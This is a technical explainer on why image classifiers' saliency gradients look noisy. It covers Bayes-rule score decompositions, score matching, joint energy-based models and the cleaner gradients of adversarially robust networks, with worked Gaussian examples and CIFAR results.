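Non-robust features are a plausible alternative explanation, since any part of the gradient that reflects a predictive pattern in the data is not arbitrary. The relabelling experiment rules out the possibility that the whole gradient is arbitrary, but the differences between retrained networks make it unlikely that the data determine all of it. How much of the gradient counts as arbitrary depends partly on whether the manifold includes directions in which images vary very slightly but in a way that predicts the class.

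| Explanation of the noise | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary extrapolation | Retraining changes the map; purely arbitrary perturbations teach a new network nothing | Most of the gradient changes, but a new network reaches 63.3% on CIFAR-10 |
| Non-robust features | Perturbations teach a new network the real classes; large gradients mark useful pixels | Ilyas and colleagues confirm the former; Shah and colleagues often find the opposite of the latter |
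| Features that share neurons | Fewer overlaps mean fewer adversarial examples | True in toy networks; weak correlation in CIFAR-10 networks with room to spare |
| Features of other images | Fixing the object's position removes the misplaced highlights | True on BlockMNIST; unknown for photographs |
| Jumping gradients | Nearly identical images have different gradients | True for the pixel that Smilkov and colleagues plotted; a linear classifier's weights can look noisy without any jumps |
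| Irrelevant features passing ReLUs | The gradient is not zero on an irrelevant patch | True, but extrapolation predicts it too, because the patch never varied |
| Strides and pooling | The pattern depends on the layers and stays in place when the image shifts | Follows from the algebra for strides; cannot explain noise in networks without these layers |

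## What does a classifier's gradient have to do with the density of its inputs?

If a classifier predicts the true class probabilities, the gradient of its log probability for a class equals the gradient of the log density of images in that class minus the gradient of the log density of all images. Its saliency map therefore depends on how probable different images are, even if nobody trained the classifier to model their density. Real classifiers only approximate the true probabilities. Researchers have trained some classifiers to fit the density of images as well, so we can check whether a better fit comes with cleaner gradients.

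### A difference between two scores

Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the density of images of class $y$, $p(x)$ the density of all images and $p(y)$ the frequency of the class. Bayes' rule states that

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)} .$$

We take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image. The frequency $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the image, so it drops out:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x) .$$

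Image generators use this identity in the other direction. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the score of $p(x)$. Adding a classifier's log-probability gradient to that estimate gives an estimate of the score of $p(x \mid y)$, so the steps lead to pictures of class $y$. This technique is called classifier guidance, and *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) studies when it can be trusted.

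The density of all images is a mixture of the class densities, so its score is a weighted average of the class scores:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j) .$$

When an image lies slightly off the data manifold, the score of every class has a long component that points back towards the thin band of realistic images. If the density falls off in the same way for every class, these components are equal and cancel in the classifier's gradient. An ideal classifier is therefore insensitive to an off-manifold direction unless the classes differ along it. A trained network can still be sensitive to such a direction because of how it extrapolates.

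### A perfect classifier that points off the data

The cancellation fails if the classes differ even slightly along a thin direction. Take two equally frequent classes in the plane, both normally distributed, with means $m$ and $-m$, where $m = (1, 0.01)$. Within each class, the coordinate $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ has variance 0.0001. We can call $x_1$ the wide coordinate and $x_2$ the narrow one, since their standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. The class scores are

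$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid \pm) = -\left(\frac{x_1 \mp 1}{1},\; \frac{x_2 \mp 0.01}{0.0001}\right).$$

When we subtract one from the other, everything that depends on $x$ cancels, leaving the gradient of the log-odds:

$$\nabla_x \log \frac{p(+ \mid x)}{p(- \mid x)} = \left(\frac{2 \times 1}{1},\; \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.0001}\right) = (2,\; 200) .$$

The two coordinates are equally informative, but even a perfect classifier is far more sensitive to the one that varies less, as in the Gaussian analysis by Ilyas and colleagues. This narrow coordinate accounts for 99.99% of the gradient's squared length. An autoencoder with a one-number code would probably take the wide axis as the data manifold, and the gradient's component along that axis would be 1% of its full length.

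The difference between 2 and 200 comes from the units. If we multiply each derivative by its coordinate's standard deviation, both become 2, so a typical variation in either coordinate has the same effect.

If the classes had the same mean in the narrow coordinate, the gradient would be $(2, 0)$, however steeply the density fell. But unequal variances would also prevent the cancellation. If both means in that coordinate were zero, and the variance were 0.0001 in the positive class and 0.00011 in the negative one, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ would be about −9 at $x_2 = 0.01$.

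Narrow directions also magnify estimation errors. Suppose we fix the variances at their true values and estimate $m$ from 10,000 examples. The narrow component of the estimate is typically off by 0.0001, which changes the narrow derivative by 2, as much as the wide derivative itself. A thousand narrow coordinates with no information about the class would together add an error of length about 63. This noise would come from the limited number of examples, so it would recur if one retrained the classifier on the same images. It therefore can't explain the large differences that Woerl and colleagues found between retrained networks.

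### Adding one function to every logit

Many saliency maps show the gradient of a logit instead of a log probability, and the Bayes decomposition does not apply to them directly. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c .$$

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit gradient by $\nabla_x g$ but leaves the predictions the same on all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit gradient is meaningless on its own. Because $g$ can be any function, one can choose the map in advance. For any picture $q$, setting $g(x) = q^\top x - z_{\text{gazelle}}(x)$ makes the new gazelle logit $q^\top x$. The gazelle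 map then shows $q$ for every image, and the classifier is exactly as accurate as before.

This objection doesn't apply to gradients of log probabilities. For class $c$, the gradient is $\nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$, and $\nabla_x g$ cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. It also cancels in the difference between two logits. But training still doesn't determine log-probability gradients off the data manifold. They also shrink towards zero as the classifier's confidence approaches 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate them.

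In practice, ordinary training restricts $g$ more than the algebra does. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero. If each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, gradient descent on the loss therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors. With 100 classes, the random initial vectors largely cancel in the average, and weight decay shrinks the remainder, so the mean logit probably varies little from image to image compared with the differences between logits. By the same argument, the loss doesn't push the logits' shared part towards the density of images.

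### Logits as log densities

The function $g$ has a use if we read the logits as a model of the images as well as the labels. Srinivas and Fleuret trace this reading to work by Bridle in 1990 and to a later proposal by Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. It defines a joint density of images and classes:

$$p_\theta(x, y = c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}{Z} .$$

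The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Computing it would require an integral over all possible images, which is out of reach. Dividing the joint density by $p_\theta(x)$ removes $Z$ and returns the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier is unchanged. This is the implicit density model. Neither $Z$ nor the model's class frequencies depend on the image, and therefore

$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid y = c) = \nabla_x z_c(x) .$$

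On this reading, a logit map shows the score of the model's density for that class. Adding $g$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies $p_\theta(x)$ by $e^g$, apart from a new normalizing constant.

For the two Gaussian classes, the logits $x_1 + 100x_2$ and $-(x_1 + 100x_2)$ give exactly the right predictions, but the density they imply grows without limit away from the data. Adding $g(x) = -\tfrac12 x_1^2 - 5000x_2^2$ to both logits gives the right density. The gradient of the positive class's logit is then the true score, $(1 - x_1,\; 100 - 10{,}000x_2)$, which is zero at the centre of the class.

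A true score can also look like noise. Over the positive class, the squares of its two components average 1 and 10,000, so the score is mostly the point's small deviation along the narrow coordinate, reversed and enlarged. Similarly, sensor noise would dominate the exact score of a photograph. Only the score of a blurred density, in which the narrow directions are wider, could be expected to look clean.

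Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks are structured, not why they are noisy. Since $g$ could make these gradients arbitrary, they were puzzled that saliency maps resembled objects at all. They hypothesised that the implicit density model of an ordinary network happens to be close to the true density of each class. If so, the gradients should become more readable as the fit improves and less readable as it worsens.

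### Score matching step by step

To change the fit, they needed a training objective that does not involve $Z$. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, compares gradients of log densities instead of the densities themselves. Write $s_\theta = \nabla_x \log p_\theta$ for the model's score. The objective is the mean squared distance between this and the true score:

$$J = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert^2 .$$

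The average runs over real images. Nobody knows the true score, but it can be eliminated. Expanding the square gives

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 \lVert s_\theta \rVert^2 - s_\theta^\top \nabla_x \log p\right] + \text{constant} .$$

The constant is the average squared length of the true score, which does not depend on the model. In the middle term, we use $p\,\nabla_x \log p = \nabla_x p$ and integrate by parts, assuming that $p\,s_\theta$ vanishes at the edges of the input space:

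$$\mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta^\top \nabla_x \log p\right] = \int s_\theta^\top \nabla_x p \; dx = -\int p \,\sum_i \frac{\partial s_{\theta,i}}{\partial x_i}\, dx .$$

The sum in the last integral is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of $\log p_\theta$. The objective becomes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr} \nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x) + \tfrac12 \lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) \rVert^2\right] + \text{constant} .$$

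The objective now depends only on the model's derivatives at real images. It is lower when the model's log density curves downwards and has a small slope at those images, as it does near a peak. As a check in one dimension, suppose the data have mean zero and variance $v$, and the model's log density is $-\tfrac12 a x^2$. The objective is then $-a + \tfrac12 a^2 v$, which is smallest at $a = 1/v$, so the model recovers the right variance.

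Srinivas and Fleuret applied this to the logit $z_y$ of each training image's true class. Computing the trace exactly would mean finding 3,072 second derivatives for one CIFAR image, so they estimated it by adding a little noise $v$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel:

$$\operatorname{tr} \nabla_x^2 z_y(x) \approx h(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[z_y(x + v) - z_y(x)\big] .$$

When random noise is added to an image, the slope of the true class's logit contributes nothing to the average change in that logit, because the noise is as likely to point up the slope as down. The remaining change comes from the curvature, so score matching trains the logit to fall when noise is added. Estimating the curvature this way takes only one extra run of the network per noise sample. Because a ReLU network has zero second derivatives almost everywhere, the method replaces the ReLUs with softplus,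 a smooth approximation.

With finitely many images, the model can push the trace towards minus infinity by placing an ever sharper spike at each one. To prevent this, they also penalised the square of the trace estimate. The full training loss is the cross-entropy, the usual loss $-\log p_y$, plus

$$\lambda\left(h + \tfrac12 \lVert \nabla_x z_y \rVert^2 + \mu h^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.001, \quad \mu = 0.0001 .$$

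The stabilising term also limits how sharply peaked the density can be. The sum $h + \mu h^2$ is smallest at $h = -1/(2\mu) = -5000$, or about −1.6 per input, so the penalty increases if the trace falls any lower. A Gaussian with that curvature would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 in each input, comparable to the overall spread of pixel values under common scalings. The experiment therefore tests alignment with a heavily blurred density, which helps the appearance of the maps.

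### Four networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret compared four 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The first had no penalty, and the second had the score-matching penalty. The third was trained with "anti-score-matching", which reverses part of the objective to raise the trace, up to a threshold, and so worsens the density model. The fourth had a penalty only on the squared length of the logit gradient.

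They judged each density model partly by its samples. They generated these by starting from random inputs and following the gradient of a class's logit uphill, then labelled them with an independently trained classifier. The GAN-test score is the percentage of samples classified as the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
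| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the samples looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were smoother and less noisy. People could also recognise the object more easily in these two networks' logit-gradient maps. The anti-score-matched network had the noisiest maps.

The gradient-norm penalty beat explicit score matching on the GAN-test and reduced accuracy less. The penalty is one of the two terms in the score-matching objective, but on its own it does not fit a density, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why it works so well. Further tuning narrows the difference. Among 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, two scored above 80.07%, and the best scored 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%. But seven of the 20 scored below the unpenalised network, and raising $\mu$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 at the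 original $\lambda$ reduced the score from 73% to 41%.

These results therefore do not separate the effect of fitting the density from the effect of smoothing the function. Raising the trace makes the logit increase under added noise, so anti-score-matching damages both the density fit and the smoothness. The networks with readable gradients also responded less, or more stably, to small changes. Adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are also perceptually aligned, share this property.

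Another measurement counts against the hypothesis about ordinary networks. The density ratio between a noisy image and the original is $e^{z_y(x+\eta) - z_y(x)}$, since $Z$ cancels. On average over the dataset, the unpenalised network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which makes it hard to credit the structure in its maps to a good density model. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they have not explained why ordinary training would align the two densities, and suggest that stochastic gradient descent may implicitly penalise large gradients.

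### Deleting the least important pixels

To measure how well the maps explain predictions, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and recorded the accuracy. If a map is good, replacing these pixels should not increase the network's errors. Many earlier tests had recorded the change in the logit instead. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this change is exactly the log of the density ratio above, and that it can vary even when the predictions stay the same.

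When each network was tested with its own map, the score-matched and gradient-norm networks kept the highest accuracy and the anti-score-matched network the lowest. Those two networks may tolerate altered images better, so a second test used all four sets of maps to delete pixels from the unpenalised network's inputs. The score-matched and gradient-norm maps again did best, and both beat the unpenalised network's own map. The order was the same on CIFAR-10.

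If the deletion test measures faithfulness, it is strange that a network's own gradient explains it less well than another network's gradient does. The score-matched and gradient-norm maps may be better at finding the background, which any reasonable classifier can do without. Deleting pixels is also a large change to the input, while a derivative predicts the effect of a small one. The test shows that smoother maps are more useful for choosing pixels to delete, but not that they describe the unpenalised network's local behaviour more accurately.

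All of these maps show logit gradients, which can change even when the network's predictions don't. The penalties act on the true class's logit, so a network can partly satisfy them by adding the same function of the input to every logit. The falls in accuracy show that the predictions did change, but only maps of log-probability gradients could show how much of the cleaner appearance comes from the classifier's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain decisions, but for people who must use them, they recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient-norm penalty.

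### Training one network to classify and to generate

A year earlier, Grathwohl and colleagues had already trained the implicit density model directly. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, maximises $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$. The former term is ordinary classifier training. For the latter, let $F(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$, which is the log density without its constant. The gradient with respect to the weights is

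$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta F(x')\big] .$$

Training raises $F$ at real images and lowers it at images drawn from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues drew these images by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an image along $\nabla_x F$ and adds a little noise. They took 20 steps for every weight update. They usually continued from earlier samples, which saved time but made training less stable.

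On CIFAR-10, the joint model was 92.9% accurate. The same design trained only to classify reached about 93.6%, and the standard version reached 95.8% with batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations that the joint model omits. On CIFAR-100, joint training reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 72.2%. The joint model was much more robust to attacks than an ordinary classifier, but at many attack sizes it was less robust than networks trained specifically to resist them.

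In a test that bears directly on the gradient, they started from noise and changed the image until the classifier gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary classifier reached that probability on unstructured noise, whereas the joint model's images contained recognisable parts of cars. The shift objection doesn't apply here because the procedure raised the class probability rather than a logit. Fitting the density had changed the classifier's decisions. The joint model fit the density only moderately well. It gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher density than a random photograph of a house number in 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

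Grathwohl and colleagues reported that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with other settings. *JEM++* (2021) proposed improvements to the procedure, but *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still gives unstable training as a reason to look for other samplers. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) notes that the models also remained much less robust than adversarially trained networks, and it combines the two kinds of training. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the instability and the poor samples to Langevin-based training. It uses adversarial training for the density as well, and reports better samples than those of some strong diffusion models.

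In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how joint training affects attribution maps. They trained 11 joint models with the same architecture and data but different weights $\alpha$ on the density term, from 0 for a pure classifier to 1 for a pure density model. They compared the ImageNet models' maps with maps of the regions that people had clicked on as useful for recognising the object.

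With $\alpha = 0$, the maps were diffuse and fragmented. At $\alpha = 0.3$, they concentrated on the object and matched the human maps best, but the match declined as the density term grew further. The Bayes decomposition may explain the decline, since a class prediction depends on the differences between class densities, and a model can fit the overall density $p(x)$ well while getting those differences wrong. Chang Ortega and colleagues similarly attribute the loss of focus to weaker pressure to classify.

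This is better controlled evidence than a comparison between unrelated networks, and it supports the idea that some density modelling makes maps more readable. But agreement with people does not show that a map is faithful to the network. The models were also trained on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder, to keep the compute for ImageNet manageable, so the comparison does not isolate the noise in an ordinary classifier's pixel gradients. A baseline with the same autoencoder but no joint training did worse than the models with an intermediate $\alpha$, so the autoencoder alone does not explain the improvement.

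### When accurate predictions guarantee an accurate gradient

The Bayes decomposition describes an ideal classifier, and a real one with nearly correct probabilities may still have a very different gradient. Sahu and colleagues proved this with a small, rapid oscillation. Where the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ is not too close to 1, they multiplied it by $1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)$ and adjusted the other classes so that the total stayed at 1. The gradient of the log probability then changes in the $x_1$ direction by

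$$\frac{n\delta \cos(n x_1)}{1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)} .$$

If $\delta = 1/n$, the predictions converge to the true probabilities as $n$ grows, but the gradient error does not shrink. If $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the predictions still converge, but the gradient error grows without limit. Srinivas and Fleuret had used a similar sine wave to show that two networks with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients.

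Sahu and colleagues checked the construction on two classes with 50 normally distributed inputs. They measured the excess cross-entropy, which is how much the loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. With $\delta = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the excess from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared gradient error stayed near 0.34. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the error rose from about 4 to about 300 even though the excess fell.

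The data in this example vary freely in all 50 dimensions, so no direction is off-manifold. A gradient can therefore be noisy without extrapolation, and it can be wrong at the data points themselves even when the predictions there are almost perfect. This strengthens the case that rapid local fluctuations are a separate source of noise.

Sahu and colleagues also proved that smoothness rules the problem out. A wave of height $a$ and frequency $n$ has maximum slope $an$ and maximum curvature $an^2$, so its squared slope equals its height times its curvature. If the curvature cannot exceed a fixed limit, a low wave must also have gentle slopes. Their theorem concerns images with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, as in a diffusion model, and requires the classifier's first and second derivatives to obey limits that the true probabilities also satisfy. If the excess cross-entropy is at most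 $\varepsilon^2$, then for $d$ inputs the mean squared gradient error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows for rare classes. They constructed an example whose error is of order $\varepsilon$, so no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ is possible in general. Reducing the excess a hundredfold therefore guarantees only a tenfold reduction in the bound.

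In a test on MNIST, two classifiers differed only in their activation functions. One used smooth functions, and the other used ReLUs and similar functions with kinks. They had almost the same accuracy on noisy digits (86.7% and 86.1%) and almost the same loss (0.4013 and 0.4018), but the smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and second derivatives. When each was used to guide a diffusion model, a separate classifier recognised more of the digits generated with the smooth one as the intended digits. One pair of networks is limited evidence, but it shows that the loss alone is not enough to tell which classifier has the better gradient.

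The guarantee does not extend to most saliency maps. ReLU networks lack the second derivatives the theorem requires, and Sahu and colleagues note that typical deep networks may violate some of its other conditions. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ also makes the bound useless as the added noise shrinks to zero, and a clean photograph has no added noise.

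## Why do adversarially robust classifiers have cleaner gradients?

Training a classifier to resist small changes to its input penalises its gradient in every direction. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the data manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can lose much of its sensitivity in other directions with less loss of accuracy. This would explain why robust classifiers often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients whose structure people recognise as belonging to the object or class. Experiments broadly support this explanation, although smoother decision boundaries and sparser gradients may also contribute.

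### Two ways to train for robustness

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and co-authors made standard, fits the network to attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y) .$$

For each training image, an attack looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps up the loss gradient and pulls the total change back whenever it exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked image.

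A gradient-norm penalty trains on unmodified images and adds $\lambda \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert^2$ to the loss. Adversarial training with a small $\varepsilon$ acts like a similar penalty, and the kind of attack determines which norm of the gradient is penalized. This is because adversarial training minimizes the worst loss near each image. To first order, that loss is $L + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2$ if the attack can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, and $L + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$ if it can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

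### How researchers found the link

Tsipras and co-authors noticed that adversarially trained networks had loss gradients that people could interpret, and called this an unexpected benefit of robustness. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain it by comparing the gradient with the image itself. They defined the alignment as

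$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla_x z|}{\lVert \nabla_x z \rVert} .$$

For a linear two-class classifier without a bias term, $\alpha(x)$ is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary. At a given image, a more robust classifier of this kind must therefore have a gradient closer in angle to the line through the image vector.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet with gradient-norm penalties of different strengths. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although it levelled off on MNIST. But across individual ImageNet images, the two had no visible correlation. The median inner product of the image and the gradient, $x^\top \nabla_x z$, was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the product was negative about as often as it was positive. Smoother gradients alone could explain the higher alignment, because the inner product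 of two smooth images tends to be larger in magnitude than that of a smooth image and a noisy one.

Like adversarial training, randomised smoothing produces cleaner gradients, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. They changed an image's pixels until the classifier gave a chosen class a high score. With an ordinary network, this usually produces a grainy version of the original image, but with the smoothed classifiers it produced images that resembled the chosen class.

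### Training the gradients directly

If robustness leads to recognisable gradients, recognisable gradients might also lead to robustness. To find out, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unaltered images and penalised the angle between each class's logit gradient and a target vector $g(x,c)$:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_c \left(1 - \frac{\nabla_x z_c^\top\, g(x,c)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_c \rVert\, \lVert g(x,c) \rVert}\right) .$$

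The simplest target was $r_c - x$, the direction from the image towards one arbitrary training image $r_c$ of the class. A more principled target, computed with a diffusion model, was the score of the class minus the score of all images. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the true log probability of the class. Both scores were for images with a moderate amount of added noise. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a strong combination of attacks.

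| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack, length 0.5 | Per-pixel attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets did better than adversarial training. The network trained with the diffusion targets had an accuracy of 74.79% without an attack and 65.96% under the Euclidean attack, compared with 54.99% and 46.04% for a network trained against Euclidean attacks. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust.

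There is a simple geometric reason why the direction of the gradient matters. If the logits are linear near the image, the distance to the boundary with class $j$ is

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert} .$$

An off-manifold component increases the denominator without helping to separate real images. In the network that Bordt and colleagues trained on generated digits, the on-manifold component averaged 31% of the gradient's length. If the same held for the difference between two logit gradients, removing the off-manifold component would move the boundary about three times as far away.

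It is less clear that recognisability itself matters. Pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary image per class already gave 46.63% under the Euclidean attack. The target $r_c - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac12 \lVert x - r_c \rVert^2$, a very smooth function, so the penalty also encourages the network to be smooth. Training with targets that are equally smooth but meaningless to people would separate the effect of recognisability from that of smoothness.

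### Off-manifold robustness

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed that robust classifiers have recognisable gradients because they are particularly insensitive to changes that lead off the manifold. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be its off-manifold component. A model output $f$ has relative off-manifold robustness $\rho$ at an image if

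$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho .$$

A small $\rho$ means that the off-manifold component of the noise causes little of the change in the output. Their first theorem states that, as the noise vanishes, this condition is the same as on-manifold gradient alignment, which requires that

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2} \le \rho .$$

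For small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $g^\top u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$. The off-manifold noise changes the output only through $g_{\text{off}}$, so its mean square effect is $\sigma^2 \lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and gives the second ratio.

The theorem therefore restates the geometric fact that a function barely responds to small steps in directions where its gradient is small. The ratio equals $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is the on-manifold share of the gradient's length, so it is about 0.90 for the network trained on generated digits. For larger noise, the equivalence depends on how curved the manifold and the function are. The theorem does not explain why robust training should lower the ratio.

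### Why a uniform penalty has uneven effects

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain the lower ratio by splitting the gradient-norm penalty into two parts:

$$\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2 = \lambda \lVert g_{\text{on}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty treats all directions alike, but only reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ raises the classification loss, because it makes the training images harder to separate. Reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ does not change the fit to images on the manifold. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mainly the off-manifold component, while a very strong one should also reduce on-manifold sensitivity and with it the accuracy. They offer this as an argument rather than a proof, and acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why off-manifold robustness emerges.

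A linear regression shows both the argument and its weak point. Suppose we want to predict $x_1 + 100x_2$ from two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.0001. Each input accounts for half of the target's variance, but $x_2$ hardly varies, so an autoencoder with a one-number code would probably treat it as off-manifold. With a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights, the best weights are

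$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.01}{0.0001+\lambda} .$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights | Squared gradient along $x_1$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 100) | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0.10) | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | (0.09, 0.001) | almost 100% | 9% |

The moderate penalty changes the gradient from almost entirely off-manifold to almost entirely on-manifold, but it does this by discarding an informative input. Removing the off-manifold component leaves accuracy unchanged only if that component carries no information about the class. If ordinary networks use faint but predictive patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, cleaning the gradient lowers accuracy, and all the robust ResNet-18s in the first table were indeed less accurate on unaltered images.

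### Signal and distractor

A gradient that lies along the data manifold may still include irrelevant changes. In photographs of cats and dogs, the background can vary without making the image unrealistic, but it should not affect the classification. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju therefore use a mask to divide each image into two parts. The distractor consists of pixels whose joint distribution is the same for every class, and the signal is the remaining pixels. They choose the mask that makes the signal as small as possible. They hypothesise that people recognise a gradient if and only if it lies on the signal manifold, meaning that it describes realistic changes to the signal alone.

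Their second theorem states that a Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the true class probabilities, has such a gradient. The proof uses the Bayes decomposition, in which the classifier's gradient is the score of one class minus a weighted average of all the class scores.

They assume that every class's score is tangent to the data manifold, so the difference between two class scores is tangent too. They also assume that the distractor contributes the same term to every class score, so this term cancels in the difference.

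Both steps need stronger assumptions. They define the classifier away from the manifold by spreading the data out with noise, which gives the class scores off-manifold components. These components need not cancel, even for a perfect classifier, as the example of the two Gaussian classes showed.

The distractor can also fail to cancel. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is whether they match. Each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so one of them is a distractor by definition, but a perfect classifier needs both.

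Many datasets also have no distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit is informative, and in datasets with many varied classes, the background often helps predict the class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju warn that for such datasets, even an ideal classifier's gradient would not single out one part of the image.

### Three regimes on CIFAR-10

To test the account, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm penalties, randomised smoothing, a penalty on changes under noise, and adversarial training against Euclidean attacks. They varied the strength of each method and used ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with 128-dimensional codes to find the tangent space at each image, then compared how much random on-manifold and off-manifold steps of the same length changed the output.

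With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the regularisation became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Eventually on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
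| Weak robustness | Not yet lower off the manifold than on it | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold than on it | Still high | Recognisable |
| Excessive robustness | On-manifold sensitivity falls as well | Falls sharply | Less recognisable |

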